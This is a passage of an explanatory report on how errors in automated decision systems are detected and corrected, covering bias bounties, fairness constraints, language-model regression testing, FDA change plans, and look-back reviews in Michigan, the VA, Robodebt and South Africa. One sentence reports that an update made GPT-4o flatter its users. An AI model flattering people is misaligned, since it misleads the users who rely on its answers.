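Testing many patches on the same cases makes luck more likely, because participants learn something from every acceptance and rejection. Globus-Harris and colleagues allow for this by accepting a patch when its measured improvement is at least three-quarters of *e*. With enough test cases, the true improvement is then very likely to be at least half of *e*, and the maximum number of patches doubles to 2/*e*. The number of cases their proof requires is

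65 × ln(2*U*/*δ*) / *e*³

where *U* is the number of submissions and *δ* is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For 1,000 submissions, a 5% chance of failure and an *e* of 0.01, this is about 690 million cases. The formula describes the worst case, and extra submissions add little to it, but no council could meet it. A more practical safeguard would be to test each promising patch once more on new cases before installing it.

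The acceptance rule also works against small groups. Suppose a patch lowers the error rate from 40% to 10% for a group that makes up 0.5% of applicants. The overall improvement is 0.15 points, so the lender rejects the patch if *e* is one point. No patch for a group that small could pass, even if it removed every error. Lowering *e* would help, but halving it requires about eight times as many test cases.

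Gains from successive patches can shrink quickly, as a trial with 83 students in 36 teams showed. One of the most successful teams lowered its model's error rate from 28.0% to 16.7% with 15 patches. Two patches, one for men and one for women, replaced the original model for everybody and produced nearly all the improvement. The other 13 together removed 0.3 percentage points. The last covered only 0.09% of people, whose measured error rate fell from 56% to 32%. The trial left out the safeguards against reusing test cases, so some of the later gains may have been luck.

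Some participants may submit false patches. Testing on hidden cases exposes a patch supported only by examples chosen because the old model did badly on them, since the improvement will not recur on the hidden cases. Testing is less effective against sabotage, because a submitted model could do well on ordinary applicants but refuse everyone from one small town that the test cases happen to omit. The lender should therefore inspect a patch before letting it decide real applications, although this is slower than a fully automatic system.

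The procedure also treats the recorded answer as correct, so if the hospital had patched its cost model this way, the model would have become better at predicting cost. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that patches cannot correct for people or facts missing from the data. They suggest that if a group's error rate stays high after many people have tried to lower it, the organisation probably needs better data about that group.

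Companies may have little reason to act on what outsiders find. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (2025) describes similar criticism, and the objection that a company running its own bounty has a conflict of interest. Automatic patches would make repairs faster once an error is found, but the company would still choose *e*, the test data and whether to hold a bounty.

### Fairness constraints in eight evaluations

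An organisation can also adjust decisions directly so that groups get similar results. Narla tested a widely available tool that does this by choosing a separate cut-off for each group. The eight evaluations covered subjects such as criminal justice, lending, health care and education. In 14 combinations of dataset and model, the groups' rates of positive predictions initially differed by more than 20 percentage points, and the tool narrowed the gap in nine. In four combinations the gap was initially below 5 points, and the tool widened it in three.

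This supports measuring the gap before trying to correct it, but there is little evidence for a general rule. Two of the eight evaluations used the same law school data. The three small gaps that widened came from only two datasets and grew by 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points.

The five failures among the large gaps turned out to be problems of measurement. Four involved tiny groups. The criminal justice test data included one Native American defendant, for instance, so a single prediction set that group's rate at either 0% or 100%. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, 13 of the 14 gaps narrowed. (This makes the figures more reliable, but nobody is then checking how the system treats the people left out.)

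In the remaining failure, the model had almost memorised its training records. The tool chose its cut-offs on those same records, and the gap between girls and boys on new records grew from 24 points to 36. When Narla chose the cut-offs on separate records, the gap shrank to less than 1 point.

Equal results can also hide worse treatment for everyone. One lending model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. With the constraint, the two rates were nearly equal, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from less than 4%. Only 20% of borrowers actually defaulted. The constraint may not fully explain the increase, because the tool also switched to a goal that gives equal weight to accuracy on defaulters and on people who repay. Narla did not test that switch separately.

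Models lost different amounts of accuracy even when the constraint reduced the gap by nearly the same proportion. In one evaluation on the law school data, the constraint removed 96% to 97% of the gap for all three models, but one model lost 1 point of accuracy and another lost 16. An organisation should therefore compare several models before it adopts a constraint.

### Correcting a language model

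A patch to a scoring model can apply to one group without changing other decisions. A language model uses largely the same weights for every subject, so training it to correct one fault can change its answers elsewhere. Suppose a council's model too often tells residents that they do not qualify for a water bill discount. After training on corrected examples, it might start telling people above the income limit that they do qualify, or become too lenient about parking fines. Such effects are hard to predict, as OpenAI found when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

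Developers look for side effects with regression tests, a fixed set of questions that they run again after every change. The set should include questions that test for every fault they have already corrected, in case it returns. But a small set can miss rare problems. If a change spoils one answer in 1,000, a test of 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of including none of the spoiled answers. With 3,000 questions, the chance is 5%. A larger set doesn't help if none of its questions test the behaviour that changed.

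A rollback avoids new side effects because people have already used the earlier version, but it also restores that version's faults. A council that buys access to a model can roll back only if the provider still offers the old version, so it should ask before signing a contract how long each version will remain available.

Some errors can be fixed without changing the weights. If the council's model keeps using last year's income limit, a short program can look up the current limit and add it to each conversation. Changing the model's general instructions is also quick, but it affects every conversation and needs the same regression tests.

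### Checking the repair on new cases

A repair that works on old cases may fail on new ones, particularly if the team designed it around the cases that exposed the fault. The measured error rate may also fall even if the repair has no effect. Suppose the northern district has 60 honest applicants a month and a steady true error rate of 12%. Chance alone will typically put the measured monthly rate about 4 percentage points above or below that. If the office acts after an unusually bad month, the next month's rate will probably be lower anyway.

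To have an 80% chance of confirming that the share of honest applicants flagged fell from 15% to 10%, the office would need about 680 honest applicants from before the repair and 680 from after it. At 60 a month, the second group would take more than eleven months to collect. Running a frozen copy of the old model alongside the new one would shorten the wait, because the office could compare both models on the same people. If the new model corrects the old one's decision for 7% of honest applicants and introduces an error for 2%, this comparison would take about 275 honest applicants, or under five months. Either method requires the office to find out which applicants were honest, including some whom the models flagged.

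The office should decide beforehand what would count as success. In Narla's evaluations, the gap never fell below the conventional threshold of 10 points for nine of the 21 constrained models. For one of those nine, it fell from 29 points to 19. An office that checked only whether the gap had narrowed would have recorded that as a success and stopped investigating.

Correcting future decisions leaves the past ones as they were, so a look-back review has to find the people whom the old model harmed.

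### Planned changes to medical devices

Regulators approve a particular version of a product, which can make repairs slow. If every update to a medical device needs a new application, a manufacturer may leave a known weakness in place. The United States lets manufacturers get some changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they may have. The regulator reviews the plan with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that some modifications still require a new application.

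An update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, shows how a plan can work. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the new version had to meet the same targets as the original for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The developers tested it on a locked set of cases, and no patient appeared in both the training and the test data. They also had to show that it was not meaningfully worse than the old version for particular subgroups. This subgroup requirement is a stronger safeguard than an overall accuracy target, although the comparison would be imprecise for a small subgroup.

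American law also limits how far a series of updates can shift the standard for other products. Manufacturers can get many devices cleared by showing that they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under the U.S. Code (2022), manufacturers must compare the new device with the version of the existing device from before any planned changes.

The European Union has a similar arrangement. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a provider can avoid a new assessment if it defined a change in advance and documented it, but that the Act does not specify how detailed the definition must be. The EU may also add change plans to its separate rules for medical devices. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* warns that such plans cover only changes the manufacturer can foresee when it applies, which limits their use for correcting unexpected errors.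 For example, a plan to retrain a model each year on new spending data would presumably not cover a switch from predicting spending to illness, so a manufacturer that discovered it had chosen the wrong target would probably have to apply again.

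## Correcting past decisions, and why known errors persist

In the earlier example, a council's software kept applying the old income limit for the water bill discount after the limit rose in April. Suppose the limit rose from £14,000 to £15,000, and the council corrects the software in November. A household with an income of £14,600 that applied in June and was refused will keep paying the full bill until somebody reopens the decision.

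The council has to find each wrong refusal before it can reopen the case. If the software recorded the income and the limit behind each refusal, it takes a clerk minutes to list every refused household with an income between £14,000 and £15,000. If it recorded only the outcomes, the council has to write to everyone it refused and ask for their incomes again. A council that kept its logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum would have lost the records of April's refusals before it found the fault.

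The household needs a notice that the refusal was wrong, with the income and limit the software used, because the income on file may also be wrong. If the household disputes that income, it needs a reviewer who can consider facts outside the file and overturn the decision, because a clerk who can only re-enter the same figures will get the same answer. The council also has to decide how much to pay, since refunding the discount from June would not cover court costs for a household that fell behind on the full bill.

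A look-back review does this for everyone the error may have affected, whether or not they complained. It still misses some people, such as a household that read the old limit on the council's website and never applied. That household appears in no record of refusals, so the council could reach it only by advertising the mistake.

### Rights to an explanation or a human decision

European and British law give individuals some of these protections. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets organisations leave important decisions entirely to a computer only if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. It allows most such decisions on other legal grounds too, but keeps a right to human review and sets stricter limits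 on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation.

| | GDPR Article 22 | UK Act of 2025 | AI Act Article 86 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions covered | Significant decisions based solely on automated processing | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Significant adverse decisions based on the output of most Annex III high-risk systems, even if a person makes the final decision |
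| What the person can demand | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision | The same, plus information about the decision | An explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |
| Software that runs only on human-written rules | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Duty to reopen other people's decisions | None | None | None |

(Where a law authorises the automated decision, as with many benefits, the GDPR leaves the safeguards to that law.)

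Article 22 may not apply if a member of staff takes part in the decision, and organisations can exploit this by having a clerk approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. Article 86 covers decisions in which people take part, but it gives the affected person a right to an explanation, not to a different decision. Article 86 also depends on the Act's high-risk rules, so the 2026 amendment has in effect postponed it to December 2027 as well.

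All three rights depend on somebody using them. If the council refused 300 households under the old limit and 12 of them objected, it would have to deal with those 12, but none of the three provisions would require it to look for the other 288.

### Michigan's look-back review

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and impose penalties. The agency then stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases by itself and re-examined the system's earlier findings. Reviewers finished a first batch of 22,427 cases in late 2016. They overturned 93% of the findings, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and FOX 17 (2016) reported that 2,571 people were due refunds totalling $5.4 million.

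The complete review ended in August 2017 with a lower reversal rate. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives separate reversal percentages for cases that the computer resolved alone and cases that also went to an investigator. The numbers of reversals below are calculated from those percentages.

| How the agency made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
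| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| Total | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

None of these people had appealed. Only 4,955 other cases, about 7% of the total, had gone through appeals, so the agency would have left most of the wrong findings in place if it had waited for complaints.

A person could still owe money after a reversal. According to the agency, most of the reversed cases involved people who had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud, though some of its evidence of overpayment was poor. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published in May of that year, partway through the review of cases that involved staff, gave the reasons for 6,872 reversals. In 72% of them, the agency had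 averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a cook earns $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits. Her average is $500 a week, so she appears to have been working in weeks when she truthfully reported no wages.

Putting a person in the process also has limits, since 44% of the findings that investigators had handled were reversed on review. The investigators' cases may have differed from the others, so the gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much the investigators helped. A right that applied only to decisions made solely by computer might have excluded all 22,589 cases that investigators handled.

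By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. Compensation for other losses took much longer. Claimants sued in 2015, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement in October 2022. A judge approved it on 29 January 2024, with payments due by the end of March (Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024)). By then, people wrongly accused in the first months had waited about ten years.

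Most of those affected received nothing from the settlement. The agency had at first estimated their number at up to 40,000, but in 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the case to people from whom the state had first taken money on or after 9 March 2015. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), that left 8,205 people, of whom 3,206 filed claims. After legal fees and costs, about $13.2 million remained, an average of roughly $4,100 per claimant. The lawyers said that everyone who was paid got back more than the state had taken. The other 4,999 people whom the lawyers had identified as eligible did not claim. Automatic payments, based on the state's records of what it had seized, would presumably have reached many of them.

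### The audit of veterans' death benefits

Michigan stopped making automatic findings before it reviewed the old ones. In another American benefits system, staff recorded a defect in 2020, and the software still had it five years later.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays a monthly benefit to the survivors of veterans who died because of their military service. Its software extracts data from death certificates and application forms and applies fixed rules to it. If a claim meets every rule, the software can grant it, authorise the payment and write the letter without anyone reviewing the claim. Claims that it cannot grant go to staff, so the software never denies a claim.

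The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans' Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covered about 8,100 grants from September 2023 to August 2024. The auditors drew two random samples of 80, one of deaths involving high blood pressure, where early tests had suggested more mistakes, and one of deaths from all other causes. Because the high blood pressure group was much smaller, each file sampled from it represented about 13 decisions, compared with about 94 for each file from the other group, and the auditors weighted the results accordingly.

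| Problem | Files with the problem, out of 160 |
| --- | --- |
| Decision did not list the evidence as required | 160 |
| Explanation shorter than the manual required | 159 |
| Letter omitted findings in the survivor's favour | 145 |
| Internal summary listed conditions in the wrong order | 134 |
| Wrong payment | 9 |

The auditors concluded that at least 8,000 of the 8,100 grants had a legal or procedural defect, but that the evidence supported most of the grants. Typically, the survivor was entitled to the money but received a letter that did not properly explain why.

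Some of the omissions could still matter. American law requires the VA to summarise the evidence it considered and to state any findings in the claimant's favour, for example that a widow was validly married to the veteran. Those findings bind officials who later review the case, unless there is a clear error. A widow whose letter omits the finding may not know that she can rely on it.

The payment errors are harder to estimate because the auditors found only nine. Their central estimates were 418 wrong payments in the year, about 5% of the grants, with a 90% range from 124 to 713, and $6.7 million in improper payments. They chose to publish cautious lower limits of 189 wrong payments, or 2%, and $2.7 million. In WFDD's *Audit finds VA automation glitch ruined 98% of veteran survivors' benefits claims*, a lawyer describes a case in which the software treated pulmonary hypertension, a disease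 of the blood vessels in the lungs, as the ordinary high blood pressure that the VA had already linked to the veteran's service.

WFDD's headline misstates the audit's findings. The 98% is the share of grants with any defect, including a list in the wrong order, and every sampled claim had been granted. Even at the top of the auditors' range, wrong payments were below 9%. The article also describes the $2.7 million as overpayments, but the auditors' figure includes underpayments. The audit examined only automated grants, so it provides no evidence about survivors whose claims staff refused.

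In April 2020 a VA analyst reported the missing evidence in the department's defect-tracking system, noting that automated decisions listed only the death certificate. The office responsible closed the report that month without taking action. It reasoned that the letter and the decision would together satisfy the law, because the letter would mention the application and the decision would mention the death certificate. Staff told the auditors that automation of these claims began in May 2020, which would mean the defect was reported before the system went live, but the VA's formal reply dates the start of automation to November 2019.

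Later quality checks could not have brought it back to anyone's attention. The reviewers' checklist for claims handled by staff covered whether the decision summarised the evidence and followed the required procedure. The checklist for automated claims covered whether the software had read the data correctly, followed its own rules and reached the right outcome. It omitted the items that nearly always failed, which were the list of evidence, the favourable findings, the explanation and the internal summary.

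At least 7,900 decisions had broken a rule in the VA's manual that required a long explanation. In March 2025, the month the auditors presented their early findings, the VA ended this breach by removing the rule for all survivors' claims. This was not necessarily an evasion, since staff, like the software, often wrote short explanations, and the auditors agreed that these are often enough. But the software cannot identify a case that needs a longer one. The auditors then checked 20 new decisions from September and October 2025 and found errors similar to those in the original samples.

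In its reply of March 2026, the VA partly accepted the recommendation to fix the system. It said the decisions "comply with all legal requirements" and pointed out that the law sets no minimum number of favourable findings. This argument has some force against the claim that the letters were unlawful, because only the manual required much of the missing detail, such as form numbers and dates of receipt. It is weaker for letters that stated no favourable findings, and the office's staff had agreed with the auditors about those letters in May 2025. The VA promised to add the missing items after moving to new software, with a target date of 31 October 2026.

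The auditors also recommended a better checklist and legal advice on whether the VA's modernisation plan complied with a 2022 law. That law includes the principle that automation "should not be end-to-end", and the VA had not told Congress in the plan that some grants involved no human. The VA Office of Inspector General closed both recommendations as implemented on 8 July 2026, but still lists the recommendation to fix the system as open.

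The three recommendations do not include sending corrected letters to the 8,100 families or re-examining their payments. In a full look-back, some survivors would receive money they were owed, while others could lose a monthly benefit they had received in good faith. The lawyer quoted by WFDD thinks the VA would be unlikely to reclaim past overpayments caused by its own mistake. An organisation planning a look-back review should decide first whether it will reclaim overpayments, or people will have good reason not to cooperate.

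### Robodebt

The veterans' software mostly reached the right result but explained it badly. Australia's Robodebt scheme demanded money that people did not owe, and the government continued it for years after officials were told the method was unlawful.

From 2015 the scheme compared what people on benefits had reported earning with their annual income in tax records. Like the Michigan agency, it averaged income, but over longer periods. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when she had correctly claimed a benefit. The computer treated the difference as undeclared income and calculated a debt.

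The government had warnings from the start. The minister Bill Shorten told parliament that the initial legal advice had found the scheme inconsistent with the legislation (Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). From 2016, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions, questioned the legal basis for averaging in a series of rulings. The scheme also faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept averaging incomes until November 2019 (APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024)).

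Winning at the tribunal helped the person who had appealed and hardly anyone else. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports that the public inquiry into the scheme found the Department of Human Services "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the tribunal's decisions. The government did not appeal to the tribunal's second tier, which would have made the cases public. Each claimant therefore had to win the same argument again, usually without knowing that others had won it.

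The first repayments followed a class action, which the government settled in November 2020 by agreeing to repay A$751 million in unlawfully collected debts and add A$112 million in interest, according to a timeline by The Conversation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) then uncovered evidence that the settlement had not taken into account. Lawyers appealed against the settlement in September 2024, and the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, which a court approved on 23 June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people had registered, which makes an average of A$3,800 each, and that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

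Claimants can choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment of their losses. Services Australia expects the fixed payments to arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, and the individual ones to begin in mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). People with unusual losses, such as the loss of a home, may have to forgo the earlier payment to get one that reflects what they lost.

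### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa's government acknowledges some errors in the automated system that checks eligibility for its Social Relief of Distress grant, but it is still defending the system in court. The grant pays R370 a month to people with almost no income. People apply online, and the government checks their bank accounts and official databases every month. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that any bank deposit could count as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for someone else. Appeals also had to be made online.

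In January 2025 the High Court in Pretoria found several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional, including those authorising the automated checks. It ordered the government to accept applications in person, to stop counting gifts and one-off payments as income, and to raise both the grant and the income threshold over time. The government appealed, and at the hearing on 25 August 2026 its lawyer accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those affected could appeal and have the information corrected. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, also reports his warning that replacing automation with human decisions for about 15 million people in the system would cause "administrative paralysis".

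Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that the organisations that brought the case put the database error rate at 33% and the rejection rate for appeals at 99%. These are one side's figures, and a high rejection rate alone could mean that most of the refusals were right. But if a third of refusals were wrong and the people who appealed were typical, about 33 of every 100 appeals should have succeeded, and only one did. Appeals would then correct very few of the errors that the government says they are there to correct.

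The Treasury told the court that the changes could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year. That estimate depends on how far the grant and the income threshold rise, so it doesn't measure the cost of correcting wrong records. Paying the current grant to a million wrongly excluded people would cost about R4.4 billion a year. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had not ruled by 25 November 2026 and that the government has put its plan for a permanent replacement on hold until it does.

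### Why known errors persist

Organisations do not always fix the errors they detect. In these cases, the decisions continued, sometimes for years, after people inside or close to the organisation had identified the fault.

Often nobody was responsible for acting on a warning. Elizabeth Bundy ran internal reviews for the Australian department behind Robodebt, but she had never read a major 2017 tribunal ruling against the debts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). At the VA, the office that had written the automation rules also decided whether a reported defect in them needed fixing.

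One remedy is for an outside body to publish each recommendation and keep it open until it has seen proof of a fix. This got the VA to act on the checklist and the legal advice in ten weeks, but it has not yet produced a confirmed repair of the software. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has a similar record with the VA's disability benefits. *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026) counts 43 recommendations since 2021, of which the VA had fully implemented 28 by July 2026. Public tracking evidently gets many recommendations implemented, but it cannot force an agency to carry out the difficult ones.

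Australia's inquiry proposed a more specific remedy, a system for bringing important tribunal rulings to the department's attention. The government accepted all 56 of the inquiry's recommendations, at least in principle (Australian Government's *Government response Royal Commission Robodebt Scheme*). But the employment department had draft advice about its unlawful payment cancellations by March 2024, eight months after the inquiry reported, and still let them continue until July. That advice came from lawyers, not a tribunal, so a system for tracking rulings would not have flagged it.

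Some checks rely on the same assumptions as the system they are meant to check. If the rules in the VA's software break the law, a reviewer who checks only whether the software followed them will approve unlawful letters. The VA defended using a separate, shorter checklist for the software by arguing that the longer one is designed to find variation between human staff, which software does not have. Software does lack that variation, but if it makes the same omission every time, reviewers can find it by comparing a handful of letters with the law, so there is little excuse for leaving that comparison out.

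The Inspector General tried that remedy. Its auditors compared 160 files with the law and the manual and found defects that the VA's own reviews had not corrected in more than four years. During the year they examined, the VA's reviews after software updates and its reviews of suspicious trends led to no recommendations for improving the automation. The VA has since revised its checklist, but nobody has published results from the new one.

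An error can also last because the person affected has to disprove it. Robodebt pursued debts from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so somebody who received a letter in 2016 might have needed payslips from a job that ended six years earlier. The government already had the person's annual income and did not have to show when they had earned it.

Michigan reversed this burden during its look-back review. After the US Department of Labor disallowed averaged wages as proof, the agency overturned each finding that relied on them unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown. This accounts for most of the reversals in the cases that involved staff. Because employers often did not reply, the agency probably cleared some people who had claimed benefits while working. That seems better than leaving a fraud penalty in place based on an average, though an agency could still recover an overpayment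 that it can prove.

Finally, admitting an error can be expensive or embarrassing. Michigan's fund of fraud penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and the legislature had just used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. Every reversed penalty threatened that income. In Australia, officials avoided publicity by not appealing decisions against them.

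Outsiders can change this calculation by making inaction expensive too. WDET's *Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases* (May 2016) reported that the federal government could withhold $100 million from Michigan if the state did not re-examine its cases. The state finished its review 15 months later. Journalists, a member of Congress and the claimants' lawyers were also pressing the state, so the threat may not have been decisive.

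A public inquiry can also obtain evidence that an organisation would rather withhold. Australia set aside about A$30 million for the Royal Commission, and the evidence it uncovered led to the further A$475 million in compensation for people harmed by Robodebt. But the commission began work only in August 2022, almost three years after the government had stopped averaging incomes, so it came too late to prevent any of the debts.
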